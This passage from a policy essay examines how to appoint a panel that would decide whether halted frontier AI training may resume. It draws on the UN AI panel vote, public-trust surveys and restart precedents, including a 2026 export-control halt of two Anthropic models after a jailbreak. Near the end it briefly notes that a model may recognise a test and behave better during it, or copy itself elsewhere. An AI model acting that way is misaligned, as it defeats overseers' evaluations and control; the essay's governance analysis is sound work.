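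Paying for research seems to help more directly. Since 2018, the Degrees Initiative has funded scientists in developing countries who study ways of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. According to its *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025), the IPCC chose 14 of them as authors for its seventh report. They make up about 2% of the authors, and some might have been chosen without the grants.

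Membership can be a form of training. IPCC organisers told Standring that they sometimes select people without the strongest publication records to let them learn by taking part. That is reasonable for a report with hundreds of authors but dangerous on a panel of twelve that votes on a restart. Trainees would be better placed on the technical staff, where colleagues can check their work.

Corbera suspects in *Who writes international climate change reports?* that the shortage of authors trained in the South is a structural problem that the IPCC cannot fix. AI has some networks founded in the South to build on. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN panel, co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers, and Masakhane, which works on African languages. These networks give people a start in machine learning, but not experience of training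 frontier models.

Computing power for practice can be inexpensive. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish a training run of 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 700 hours, which would cost roughly $2,100 at $3 an hour. A trainee could train a series of smaller models, use their results to forecast the result of this run, and then check the forecast. MIRI's draft treaty would allow such runs during a halt without special approval, since its controls start at 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $210 million, which is more than any fellowship could offer.

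Someone who already trains machine-learning models might need two years to qualify, one on practice runs and old training records and one working beside the technical staff on real files. Someone starting university would need closer to ten. If 40 experienced researchers began each year, half qualified and a third of those then left for developers, the programme would add about 13 people a year. An eighteen-month halt would end before the first of them finished, so most of the first panel's members from developing countries would probably be people who already work in rich ones.

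## Whose trust does the panel need, and what earns it?

A halt would last through a decision on whether to restart only if the groups that could undo it went along with that decision. Five groups matter most, and each would look for something different when the body named its panel.

| Audience | What it wants from an appointment | What it can do if it distrusts the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Someone who won't favour the other country or leak its developers' secrets | Let its own developers restart |
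| Other states | Someone who doesn't answer to Washington, Beijing or a developer | Stop enforcing the halt, or offer developers somewhere to train |
| Developers | Someone who understands the file and doesn't work for a rival | Sue, lobby or withhold evidence |
| Researchers | Someone whose work they respect and whose interests they can look up | Refuse to serve, or dispute the findings in public |
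| The public | Someone competent who takes no money from the industry | Vote for politicians who would leave the agreement |

Suppose the body appoints an engineer who trained models at an American developer for six years, then left and sold her shares. Developers would welcome a judge who understands forecasts, though her former employer's rivals might wonder whether she is still close to her old colleagues. The Chinese government would see an American insider, and researchers would see that she published almost nothing in those six years. A Chilean professor with no industry ties would reassure the Chinese government and most researchers, but the applicant could fairly ask whether he had ever seen a large training run go wrong.

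These groups also differ in how quickly they could end a halt. A distrustful public might take years, while the American or Chinese government could do it in a week.

### The vote on the UN panel

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the forty members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Assembly had appointed two UN inspectors without a vote at the start of the same meeting, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel.

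The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and ...", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

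Better appointments could answer the complaint about transparency and might ease the fear of authoritarian influence, but the complaint about the UN's mandate would apply to any forty people. Having two Americans on the panel didn't win over the US government, which may have noticed that Europe has 12 members. That count comes from Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* and includes Russia and Turkey.

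The United States would presumably have accepted a restart panel's mandate by signing the agreement that created it, but the other two complaints would matter more, because the panel's votes would decide what American companies could train. The American representative also said that her government would support "like-minded nations" working together on AI. A panel of American allies might satisfy the United States, but China would have little reason to obey it.

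On transparency, the UN answered that three of its bodies had reviewed the candidates. From this, a rejected candidate can learn who reviewed the application but not why it failed. Britain supported the panel but wanted more openness. Its representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Rules about ties to developers would not cover this kind of tie to a government. The United Nations summary records no direct reply, although Guterres said that day that all members serve in a personal capacity. The summary also gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's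 abstention.

Ukraine had also joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, so it apparently withheld its support from all forty people because it objected to one. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against a single candidate. A restart body could let governments challenge individual candidates before the final vote. But it would need to require reasons, or governments would use the procedure to remove experts they found inconvenient, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors.

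Even the panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions.

About 60% of the UN's members, including China, voted for a panel that the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rejected. The United States can ignore an advisory report with little effect on anyone else. If it ignored a restart panel, American developers could resume training, and China would be unlikely to hold its own developers back for long. Votes from other countries would not make up for that, however many there were.

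### Whom does the public trust?

Recent surveys cover whom people trust on AI and in general, though not who should judge a training run. Scientists do well in these surveys. In one by the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above the chatbots, according to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). People distrusted the companies that build the chatbots.

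GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026) also ranks science and non-governmental organisations above business and government in public trust. But trust in all four, and in the UN, fell between 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a partisan divide in trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though not in views of AI itself. A panel of professors might therefore start with more support from one party than from the other.

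Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely by country. In a 2025 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans that year about regulating AI "effectively", 44% trusted their government, so the wording or the sample makes a large difference. Almost as many Americans, 43%, trusted the European Union to do it.

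Pew asked the same question in 25 countries and found that a median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A panel that looked like a joint US-Chinese project might keep the halt in place, but people would associate it with the two less trusted powers.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey in which the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". The paper treats this answer as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every option. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Those who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US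 government or private firms instead.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred government control to company control, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each.

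Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. International control therefore appealed least to the publics of the two countries whose governments could most easily wreck a halt. But Americans didn't oppose it either, so their government's hostility to the UN panel goes beyond the views they expressed.

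### Experts are more optimistic than the public

People can trust scientists without agreeing with them. In a 2024 survey reported by Stanford HAI, Pew asked roughly 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI experts whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
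|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

People who expect larger benefits accept larger risks, so a panel of conference speakers might approve a run that most of the public would refuse, even if both groups agreed on how dangerous it was. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that people with high incomes, good degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. This is another reason for governments to set the acceptable level of risk before the panel meets.

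### Does a panel's make-up change what people think of it?

Political scientists have tested this by describing the same decision to different people and varying who they said had made it. Most of their subjects were ordinary citizens, so the results apply only indirectly to governments.

Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, asked 2,557 Americans to imagine that the UN's refugee agency had sent eight experts to investigate how the United States was handling refugees at the Mexican border. Each person saw photographs of one of four panels, which varied by race (all white or mixed) and gender (all male or mixed). They then read either that the panel had found mistreatment or that it was satisfied.

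| Share who agreed | Eight white men | Mixed race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | 38.9% | 52.4% |
| The panel can be trusted | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| The outcome was good for Americans, after a critical report | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| The outcome was good for Americans, after a satisfied report | 44.2% | 57.3% |

Mixing only race or only gender had a much smaller effect. The mixed panel raised approval of the outcome by 13 points for the satisfied report, which was less popular than the critical one. For the critical report, the panel's make-up made no significant difference.

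Diversity had no significant effect among Republicans, whose party's administration objected to the UN's AI panel. Most Democrats called the panel fair only when it criticised the United States, while most Republicans called it fair only when it did not.

In 2021, Chow and Han repeated the experiment with 2,901 Americans and labelled some of the photographs with European and Latin American countries. The labels barely changed the results, which suggests that people had been responding to race and gender rather than guessing at nationality. But no version compared a panel from one country with a panel from eight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a nationality cap would help win public trust.

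The subject of the decision matters too. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo showed Americans an invented news story about an eight-member committee of state legislators, either all male or half female, that had raised or lowered penalties for sexual harassment. People trusted the process more when the committee included women, especially when it had decided against women's interests. When the story was about animal cruelty instead, gender balance still improved opinions of the process but no longer affected whether people thought the outcome was fair. *Female Representation and Legitimacy* found that women's presence also made committees seem more legitimate in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia.

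A restart decision is more like the animal-cruelty case, because most people would not see it as a question about one sex or race. A balanced panel would then increase people's trust in the process more than their agreement with the decision. The photographs of the refugee experts gave no evidence of their competence, yet changed how much people trusted them. The danger is that a body could win public trust in the same way for a panel that couldn't interpret a forecast.

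Citizen involvement also seems to help. Himmelroos and Setälä asked 1,243 Finns about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia, varying who had taken part. Respondents saw the decision as more legitimate when either experts or citizens had been involved, though whether they liked the outcome mattered most. Because euthanasia is largely a moral question, the result supports consulting citizens about acceptable risk more than giving them votes on technical questions.

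### Independence from industry, and unwelcome decisions

The best evidence on independence from industry comes from pesticide regulation. For *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in June 2020 in which 9,022 people in six EU countries rated procedures for approving a new pesticide. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when regulators looked only at the manufacturer's own studies than when they used other evidence.

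People were as happy for regulators to consider all relevant studies as to use only those from an independent public body. They apparently didn't mind the manufacturer's evidence as long as it wasn't the only evidence. This is encouraging for a restart panel, which has to use the developer's data but can have its technical staff run their own tests. But the experiment varied who produced the studies, not who sat on the committee, so it doesn't show how people would react to an insider with a vote.

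Moving the decision from national governments to the EU made no significant difference, but sharing it between the two levels raised support by six points. The panel might gain trust in the same way if national regulators checked and endorsed its findings.

Zeitlin and colleagues then asked the same people whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller. They showed each person one of the procedures that person had rated highest and asked whether they would accept a decision opposite to their own view if it came from that procedure. People who supported the procedure had about twice the odds of accepting the unwelcome decision as people who did not support even their highest-rated option.

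Glyphosate's opponents were much less likely to accept an approval than its supporters were to accept a ban; their odds of doing so were about a fifth as high. If half the supporters would accept a ban reached through a procedure they did not support, then by the study's ratios about 17% of opponents would accept an approval reached through such a procedure, and about 30% would accept one reached through a procedure they did support. Trust in the procedure helps a great deal, but most opponents would still reject the approval. If AI is similar, the panel will need public trust more when it approves a run than when it refuses one.

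Even the doubling may overstate the effect of procedure, because the researchers did not assign the supported procedures at random, and people who liked none of the options may be harder to please. Earlier experiments that Zeitlin and colleagues review mostly found that a fair procedure matters far less than getting the outcome one wants. In one, fairness made a difference only on issues that people considered unimportant, and few people who fear AI would consider a restart unimportant.

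Support in the pesticide experiment rose most, by 22 points, when regulators would monitor the pesticide after approval and could withdraw it if it caused unexpected harm. That was more than any change in who made the decision. A restart panel could offer something similar by approving a run in stages, publishing what it safely could about the tests at each stage, and keeping the power to stop the run. The developer would like this less than the public would, because it might spend a billion dollars on a model that the panel then stopped it from finishing.

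## Who judged earlier decisions to restart halted work?

Nobody has yet had to decide whether halted frontier AI training may resume, but regulators, scientists and city residents have made that decision about other kinds of work. In each of the four cases below, people who wanted the work to continue had much of the expertise.

| What stopped | How long it stopped | Who decided on its return |
|---|---|---|
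| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975; in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also July 1976 to February 1977 | Biologists, then city residents and councillors |
| Japan's nuclear reactors | Until August 2015 for the first to restart under new rules | A new regulator with five commissioners |
| The Boeing 737 MAX | March 2019 to November 2020 in the United States | The US aviation regulator, with outside reviewers |
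| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | The US Commerce Department |

### Biologists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. All eleven worked in or near the field, and two, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the main technique. The request had no legal force, but biologists seem to have honoured it.

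Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to settle how the work could resume. Nearly all were scientists, apart from some journalists and a few lawyers. All but a handful agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

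Almost everyone at Asilomar had a conflict of interest, and nobody had to stand aside because of it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique four months after the letter appeared, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yet these insiders wrote strict terms for themselves. The first guidelines banned several kinds of experiment, and the NIH relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of danger appeared. The biologists were probably strict partly because they knew that Congress might write harsher rules if theirs looked lenient.

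The insiders' bias showed in which risks they chose to discuss. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. This is a reason for governments to write a restart panel's question before the experts answer it.

### The residents of Cambridge

Harvard University's plan to build a special laboratory for the work alarmed some neighbours and some of its own biologists. The Cambridge city council held two crowded hearings and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* adds that the council later extended the ban by three months. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what to do next.

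The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the city manager picked nine people he described as laymen and gave them two months. Eight of them delivered the verdict after about five months. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business and had once been mayor. The other members included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer and a philosopher of science. Several of them had scientific training, so "lay" meant that they did no recombinant DNA research and had no stake in the result.

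The board spent more than 100 hours on the question. Its members visited laboratories, heard Harvard and MIT scientists for and against the work, and held a debate in which the two sides questioned each other before the board, as if before a jury. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 experiments under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the federal rules by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on the universities' biohazard committees. P4 work remained banned.

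Few people celebrated, and Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, describes George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, still calmly opposing the research, and a mayor annoyed that the council had extended the ban by only 30 days when he wanted 90. But the council then made the board's recommendations law, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and the argument died down. A permanent city committee took over supervision. In December 1977, three former board members advised it on how to do the job, according to Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, partly because the city had clear rules when other places had none.

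Two things made the board's task manageable. First, eminent scientists disagreed in public, so the residents always had someone who could spot a weak answer from Harvard. Second, the NIH had already written technical rules, so the board only had to judge whether they were good enough for Cambridge. It improved on those rules, which was easier than writing its own from scratch.

The federal committee that advised the NIH on the guidelines began as a group of scientists and soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In the month that Dahl watched the Cambridge committee, an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting on relaxing the guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977, in *Recombinant DNA*). When Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, approved looser rules a year later, he also enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved about a third of the seats for people from fields such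 as law, ethics and public health. This made it harder to accuse the biologists of quietly relaxing the rules for themselves.

### Japan's new nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), under the environment ministry, to get away from what The Japan Times (2013) called the agency's "cozy ties" with the industry. The NRA's five commissioners would write new safety rules and then judge each reactor against them.

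The government, then led by the Democratic Party of Japan, wrote guidelines on who could be a commissioner. According to *New nuclear watchdog commissioner received additional industry payment*, the guidelines excluded anyone who had been a director or employee of a nuclear plant operator in the previous three years, and required candidates to disclose donations from operators. Japan Press Weekly's *Abe aims to replace NRA members with nuclear power-related nominee* (2014), a partisan source, adds that they excluded people who had received more than a set amount from nuclear businesses in that period.

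The first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, passed this test and still faced hostile questions about his ties to the "nuclear village", the circle of companies, officials and academics around the industry (The Asahi Shimbun's *Nominee for new nuclear watchdog fails to silence critics*). He came from Japan's public atomic research institute. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, a later commissioner, joined the same institute in 1996, spent two years on the regulator's own research staff and then returned to reactor safety research (the NRA's *Profile of Commissioners*). Japan could therefore find people who understood reactors and had never worked for a company that ran one, whereas AI has no comparable institute at the frontier.

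The commission also opened before parliament had approved its members, as Yurman (2012) noted in *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*. Parliament approved them some months later.

The three-year bar covered only the commissioners. Six outside experts helped to draft the new safety rules, and four of them had each received between ¥3 million and over ¥27 million (about $40,000 to $340,000) from nuclear organisations in the previous three or four years. The NRA published the figures and said it had chosen all four in line with its regulations (The Japan Times, 2012). The rules were nonetheless expensive for the industry. By mid-2014, power companies had pledged more than $15 billion for upgrades, according to elEconomista.

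### The dispute over Satoru Tanaka

In May 2014 a new government, keener on nuclear power, nominated Satoru Tanaka to the NRA. He was a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tokyo and no relation to the chairman. Over ten years he had accepted roughly $100,000 from nuclear companies and related sources, including a foundation linked to the owner of the Fukushima plant (The Diplomat, 2014). *Pro-nuclear expert replacing NRA commissioner who raised flag on quake risk* pointed out that he would replace a seismologist who had pressed operators hard on earthquakes, while 18 reactors at 11 plants were waiting for a decision. *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator*, in the industry publication World Nuclear News, also described the choice as a break with the earlier approach.

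The environment minister told parliament that his government did not refer to the guidelines. Both houses approved Tanaka in June, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The guidelines had been one government's policy, not a law, so the next government could set them aside.

Analysts quoted in the press defended the nomination by saying that any Japanese nuclear expert would have taken industry money, after decades of close ties between power companies and universities. The same argument applies to AI. The analysts' claim was plausible for reactor engineers, but Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist nominated at the same time, had hardly any such ties. A commission of five can include one person partly funded by the industry if the other four bring different knowledge and connections.

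Tanaka served for ten years and was still a commissioner in August 2024, when the NRA agreed on its first draft refusal of a restart. This is weak evidence against the fear that he would approve every restart, but it doesn't show how much he influenced the easier approvals.

### Borrowed staff and borrowed geologists

Changing the commissioners was quicker than changing the staff. Most of the NRA's first few hundred employees came from the agency it replaced and from other government offices. To loosen old loyalties, the law required them not to return to ministries that promoted nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions in the first five years. According to the NRA, it also absorbed JNES, a technical safety organisation, in March 2014, nearly doubling its workforce. A restart body could not do the same, because there is no large organisation of former AI regulators to absorb.

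The most contentious question was whether active faults ran under certain plants. For this question, the NRA asked academic societies in geology and earthquake science to recommend specialists, and it excluded people who had taken part in earlier safety reviews of the sites. These specialists could interpret the evidence in a trench wall as well as anyone the operators employed, and their careers did not depend on the nuclear industry.

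In May 2013 the outside geologists concluded that a fault beneath the second reactor at Tsuruga was active, which would rule out running it. The operator protested, applied for a restart anyway, and in 2020 had to admit that it had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its submission. The NRA refused the application in November 2024. At another plant, Shika, the outside geologists found against the operator in 2016, but the operator later produced new mineral evidence, and in 2023 the NRA accepted that the faults were not active.

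The first reactor restarted under the new rules in August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the disaster had restarted. The NRA's approval was never enough by itself, because operators also sought the agreement of local governments, and residents went to court. In March 2016 a district court ordered a running reactor at Takahama to shut down even though the NRA had approved it, and a higher court let it restart only a year later. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest plant, passed its technical review in 2017 but produced no power until 2026. During that time the NRA barred it from operating for more than two years over poor security, and the local governor took years to consent.

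None of the restarted reactors has had a serious accident. The NRA looks competent mainly because of the flaws it found, and it has earned a fair amount of trust from a public that had good reason to be distrustful. The drawback was a delay of about a decade for many reactors. AI developers would find a delay that long very hard to accept, and so might governments that feared a rival's secret project.

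### Who cleared the 737 MAX?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. China's regulator was the first to ground the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified it, was among the last, grounding it two days after China did.

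The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. US law allows a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the regulator's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. This arrangement would appeal to any AI body short of staff. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the approximately 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. When Boeing surveyed these employees that year, 39% of those who replied reported signs of undue pressure.

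The main problem was that delegation did not get the knowledge of Boeing insiders to the FAA, rather than a lack of skill. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS had been changed during development to move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but not all the FAA staff who assessed the danger knew this. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA also knew that a company test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot had judged the result catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA.

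For the aircraft's return, the FAA kept the final decision but brought in people who had played no part in the original approval:

- A joint review, led by a former head of the US accident investigation board, included NASA and regulators from nine other jurisdictions, among them China, the European Union, Brazil and Indonesia. It examined how the first certification had gone wrong.
- A technical advisory board drew on the US Air Force, NASA, a government transport research centre and FAA staff new to the aircraft. It checked Boeing's repair.
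- Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the new pilot training with airline crews from several countries.

These reviewers understood flight-control software and worked for organizations that did not sell airliners. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required every pilot to train in a simulator. The head of the FAA, a former airline captain, flew the aircraft himself before lifting the grounding in November 2020. His flight was an effective public gesture, but it gave the public less evidence about safety than the advisory board's work did.

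Other countries no longer relied on the FAA's judgment alone. Canada and Europe ran their own test flights and approved the aircraft in January 2021, with some different conditions. China took part in the joint review but did not approve the design changes until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The pandemic and a trade dispute explain part of the delay, but taking part in the review did not commit the Chinese government to the FAA's decision.

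The repair has worked, in that investigators have not blamed MCAS for any crash since the aircraft returned to service. But Boeing's wider problems continued, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The reviewers had answered only a narrow question about a known fault, though many passengers probably took their approval to mean that Boeing was fit to build aircraft.

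### The return of Anthropic's models

The most recent case involved frontier AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary.

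The next day, 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order concerned the deployment of a model that Anthropic had already finished training, and it did not stop the company from training the next one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related point that restrictions around a model's release don't slow frontier development. The government's testers also had a complete system to attack, whereas a restart panel would have to judge one that did not yet exist.

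Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary and a former investment banker, made the formal decisions. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the original order and had not needed to. He insisted that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, but said that the assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

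### What evidence did the officials have?

The fullest account comes from the applicant, Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's method had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave that exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all eight completed it. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and it blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

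That praise covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If it is accurate, and if weaker models could already do the same thing, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model, and fixing it was a poor test of whether the model should come back. But officials at the time thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security threat, according to Politico's account, which IAPP summarises. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because CAISI published no assessment of its own. Administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*), and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about those reports while the models were still restricted.

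Amazon's interests here were mixed, unlike in a typical conflict of interest. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning put its own money at risk. But it also sells its own AI services, and Anthropic later named it among the companies that helped review the evidence. A restart body could reasonably welcome reports from such a company and check them itself, as long as the company had no say in the verdict.

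CAISI had meanwhile lost a director, Collin Burns. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April and resigned in July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Fall had been in the job for two months when CAISI went into its most important decision. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the centre still had no permanent head. Japan's government ignored a written rule to appoint the man it wanted, whereas US officials apparently discovered their objection to Burns only after appointing him.

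Part of the settlement also made the testers more dependent on Anthropic, which promised to lend technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. CAISI probably needs both. But Boeing's case shows how such help can go wrong, and the evaluators would be safer if they got the computing power from someone else.

Users had their models back within three weeks, but hardly anyone praised the process. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the result but called the policymaking ad hoc. The Harvard Law Review published doubts about whether the law allowed the order. Chatham House notes that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that the first organisations to regain access were all American. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration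 later finished a framework for reviewing new models but kept it from the public.

### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, the judges depended on the applicant's evidence. The Cambridge board learnt about Harvard's experiments largely from Harvard's scientists, the FAA used Boeing's data, the Commerce Department relied at least partly on Anthropic's tests, and the evidence at Tsuruga was false. Relying on this evidence did the least harm where people with no stake in the result could inspect the trench, laboratory or aircraft themselves.

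Formal conflict-of-interest rules seem to have mattered less than access to experts from outside the applicant's organization. Asilomar had no such rules and still produced strict terms, while Japan's government set its rule aside. Cambridge had dissenting biologists, the NRA had university geologists and a public research institute, and the FAA had NASA, the Air Force and foreign regulators. The Commerce Department had a small testing centre and a very short deadline, and its verdict persuaded the fewest people.

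In three of the cases, a second group reviewed the first group's decision and usually added conditions instead of reversing it. In the painkiller vote, by contrast, officials overruled an expert committee on one drug.

All four cases ended in a restart, mostly without harm, but this is poor evidence that the judges were skilled. Suppose a careful panel approves 95% of safe proposals and 10% of unsafe ones, while a careless panel approves everything. Suppose also that 90% of proposals are safe and that an unsafe one, if approved, causes visible harm half the time. The careful panel will then approve a proposal and see no visible harm in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of cases, and the careless panel in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. This outcome is therefore slightly more likely with the careless panel. After four such outcomes in a row, someone who initially thought a panel was equally likely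 to be careful or careless should put the chance that it was careful at about 40%. The NRA's refusal at Tsuruga is better evidence of its competence than its approvals are.

### Why a training run may be harder to judge

The people who cleared the 737 MAX knew what had gone wrong and could check whether Boeing had fixed it. Japan's regulator knew that a tsunami had cut off power to the cooling pumps at Fukushima, and Commerce had a single jailbreak to address. If governments halt frontier training because they fear future dangers, the panel will have no accident report to work from, and passing tests for known faults will be weak evidence that a model has no unknown ones. MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, also worked the same way whether or not a regulator was on board, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

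Mistaken restarts were also easier to undo. Regulators could ground an aircraft again, and a Japanese court could have a reactor shut down within a day or so. The Commerce Department got two models switched off in an evening, but only because Anthropic held the sole copies and cooperated. If someone steals a dangerous model, or it copies itself elsewhere, the panel can't recall it.

The recombinant DNA pause is the closest match, because the biologists stopped before anyone had been hurt and had to judge a danger that might not exist. They could test for it on a small scale. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice inside a high-security building. The mice did not become infected, and the result helped to justify looser rules. The small experiment could stand in for the large one because the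 biology was the same at both scales. Tests on a small AI model may not stand in for tests on a larger one, because the worry is that the larger model will do things no smaller model could.

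## Which ways of appointing the panel could work, and how does each fail?

If small tests can't settle whether a large training run is safe, a restart decision will depend heavily on the panel's judgement, and therefore on who appoints its members. Other bodies use at least six methods of appointment. Each has a serious weakness, so a restart panel would probably need to combine them.

| Method | Expertise gained | Ties admitted | Who can block or pack the panel | Speed |
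|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election by states | Whatever governments nominate | Mostly to governments | Groups of states that trade votes | Several months |
| Official's shortlist, confirmed by states | High if the official looks for it | Whatever the official accepts | The official can pack it, and a majority of states can block it | Five to twelve months |
| Nomination by science academies | Strong in science, weak in frontier training | To universities, and in some countries to the state | Academy leaders | A few months |
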